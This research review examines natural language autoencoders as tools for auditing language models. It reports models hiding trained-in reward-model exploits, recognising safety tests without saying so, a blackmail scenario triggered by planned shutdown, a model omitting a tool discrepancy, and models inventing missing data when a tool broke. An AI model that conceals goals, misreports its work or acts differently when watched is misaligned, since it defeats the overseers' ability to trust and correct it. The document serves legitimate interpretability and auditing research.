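The Russian replies came from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes switched language for no apparent reason. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

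This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The hypothesis came from the NLA, but they confirmed it independently by searching the training data and finding such examples.

In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this, since the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

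The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An auditor who read only the description from that point might have reported that the model lied.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes far fewer resources than training an NLA. But training rewards the answer whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached it. Šekrst and Geld review experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models often gave the same answer even after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. In others, models followed a misleading hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Those models are no longer current, but Opus 4.6 did much the same when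 it followed the formula for even numbers.

The issue matters most for safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that recent Claude models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, but may also suspect one without writing so. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions indicated awareness of the test 16 per cent of the time, although the model never wrote about it. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

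To get such figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random places in each response and counted the response as showing awareness of being tested if a grading model found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

In one evaluation, suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's written reasoning than in the NLA's descriptions. The evaluation places the model in a fictional company where an engineer plans to shut it down, and tests whether it will blackmail him. The researchers think the 50 places sampled usually missed the short passage where the model wrote that this might be a test, but even descriptions of activations right next to that passage did not mention one. An auditor who has an NLA should therefore still read what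 the model writes, because a stated suspicion is useful evidence, although the absence of one is hard to interpret.

Nobody has an independent record of whether a model thinks a scenario is a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA measure moved as expected when conditions changed. The measure was higher on tests than in ordinary use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried.

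Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing an artificial style or the usual format of a benchmark would respond in the same way. They seem right about the realism edits and the comparison with ordinary use. Pushing the activations may be a less direct test than it looks, because the researchers computed the direction by comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't, and Noël found that such directions depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. The figures are best used to compare one evaluation with another. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, 20 per cent on their measure does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

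### An audit with a known answer

To test whether NLAs help with a whole investigation, the researchers used a model organism built from Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide this.

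The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and use tools. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. Typically, a successful auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that linked this to known biases in reward models.

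That is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The result also has several limitations. The researchers made the NLA from the model organism, so the verbaliser had already been trained on the invented study. It may have detected a familiar kind of behaviour and filled in the rest from that training. Explanations from an NLA that read a later layer included individual biases but not the idea that connected them, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer would have missed it. The researchers had also extended their scoring rules to credit evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it.

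When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA did not help. The NLA is most useful when no such document exists or auditors cannot find it.

### Tests of what the descriptions add

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing introduced tests with known answers for NLAs built on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They began with facts that a language model might use to predict the next word but has probably not learned to state: the age group of a blogger, the period a passage of prose dates from, and the native language of a person writing in English. They asked Qwen each question in 32 phrasings. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

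This is an elicitation gap with the model as its own overseer. The gap shrinks with a better overseer, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Some of the result may also come from the verbaliser, whose warm start used descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could have learned to draw conclusions from Qwen's activations that Qwen does not draw, much as the decoder in the simulated rooms may have counted the blue objects itself.

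Another test measures whether an NLA description can reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen received 31 multiple-choice questions with one option marked in each. The mark was on the right option in the first 30 and on a wrong one in the last. Sometimes Qwen chose the wrong option only because of the mark, and sometimes it would have given the same wrong answer without it. A judge had to tell these cases apart using an NLA description. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better versions of the NLA did not help.

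Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a study in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limit for auditors, who often most need to know whether the model would have done the same thing anyway.

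The last test used clerical tasks that Qwen could not complete because a tool was broken. In some of them, it invented the missing information without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations at those points sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of honest transcripts. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

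Every score rose steeply during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions got better at naming a Taboo model's secret word but worse at indicating how Qwen had solved a maths problem or when an author had lived. Reconstruction improved throughout, so an auditor cannot use the reconstruction score to choose the most informative version of an NLA.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

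Šekrst and Geld explain why the reconstruction score is a poor guide. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a description that distinguishes it from others, but not a true account of what it does. They imagine a description that states both that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the score would be the same whether the second was true, false or missing.

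The verbaliser can also get a good score by quoting the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version that read 12 neighbouring activations at once, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Its FVE was about 0.8. A reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description still reached 0.64.

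*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) measured the difference between identifying and describing. The experiment uses the NLA's own reconstructor as a judge. The reconstructor turns each of several competing descriptions into a vector, and the description whose vector is closest to the real activation wins. This judge has an advantage over any human reader, who has no activation to compare with.

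The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is consistent with guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. A private code in the wording does not explain this failure, because rewording a description moved its vector only 2.1 per cent of the way to the vector for another activation's description.

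The experiment treats the verbaliser's original description as true. Such descriptions often contain invented details, so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, and in those cases the reconstructor would not be expected to favour the original. The true rate could therefore be somewhat higher than 60 per cent. But all the edited claims were about the conversation, which anyone can read to check them. True and false claims about what the model intends may well be harder to tell apart.

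Denamganaï proposes adding a term to the training loss that compares a true account $c_0$ with false rivals $c_1, \dots, c_K$. A standard choice is

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - S(c_0) + \max_k S(c_k)\big),$$

where $S$ is the score that an account receives in the light of the NLA's description. The loss is zero once the true account beats every rival by at least $\gamma$. The verbaliser would then earn nothing for a description that fits a false account equally well. But the trainers need to know which account is true. For claims about the text they can look it up, and for claims about the model's reasoning they are back with the problem of the guarded diamond.

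### False details

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for themes and repeated claims, and try to confirm what they find by other means.

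Repetition can mislead if the verbaliser tends to produce the same word regardless of what it is describing. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs often mentioned "book" when they described Taboo models, whatever the secret word was. An auditor who counted repetitions would have been fairly confident each time that the secret word was "book".

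Another check uses the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from a description and found that deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld add that deleting false claims related to the text had a larger effect than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the result does not extend to claims about the model's reasoning.

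Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove the false claims through training. For a final 50 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with several continuations that Qwen might write, then gave the description a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The researchers added a multiple of $(s-5)/4$ to the verbaliser's reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. Sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations fell, but the other scores did not meaningfully decline.

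Supervision throughout training worked less well. One text announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA's output placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The output of the NLA with constant supervision described a "likely university setting", which is correct but gives an auditor very little information.

Even the short version leaves out the claims that auditors care about most, because the judge was told to neither reward nor penalise claims it could not check, such as those about the model's inner state. A verbaliser could become reliable about the text but remain unreliable about graders and intentions, and its readers might then trust it more than they should.

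### Reading a model after further training

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, so auditors would like to keep using the same one after a model has been trained further. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied published NLAs for four open models, unchanged, to versions of those models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs' descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the conversations.

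The verbaliser relied on more than the hints. The user's messages and the markers around them were identical for all three words, yet at those positions the descriptions named the model's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and one of the other words at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Since the text was the same, the information that distinguished the words must have come from the activations. An auditor who does not know the word would still have to notice it among everything else the descriptions contain.

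Describing every position is also slow, since each description takes about 130 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple model to choose positions by their place in the conversation, for example whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the markers before the reply. On three of their four data sets, describing only the best 5 per cent of positions achieved 95.8 per cent of the success rate of describing them all. They needed examples of the threat to train the selector, so it is less useful against unseen threats.

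Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained one and had the NLA describe the difference. For most Taboo models this revealed the secret word, often at positions before the user's message, so the auditor did not need a good prompt. Extra training with a bonus for naming the secret words of six models raised the success rate on unfamiliar models from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma-3-12B.

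Three models trained to give bad advice were a harder test, because the secret was a tendency that no single word would reveal. A language model wrote a report from each method's output, and another graded how well the report described the training, from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens combines several older ways of reading the difference between two models. In the last column, the investigator could only ask the models questions:

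| Subject of the bad advice | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions tended to open with the genre of a text ("blog-style article") and mention financial advice only briefly, so the investigator mistook the genre for the main finding. The descriptions probably followed this pattern because the warm start trained the verbaliser to summarise texts.

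How long an NLA remains usable depends on how much the model changes. For most of the lightly retrained models, the FVE stayed about the same or rose. For the Taboo versions of Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. The original NLA no longer worked for Qwen2.5-Coder after more than 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, mostly on code. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments favour an NLA trained before the secret appeared, but if reinforcement learning changes a model as much as further training changed Qwen2.5-Coder, that NLA may be useless by the time the model has a secret.
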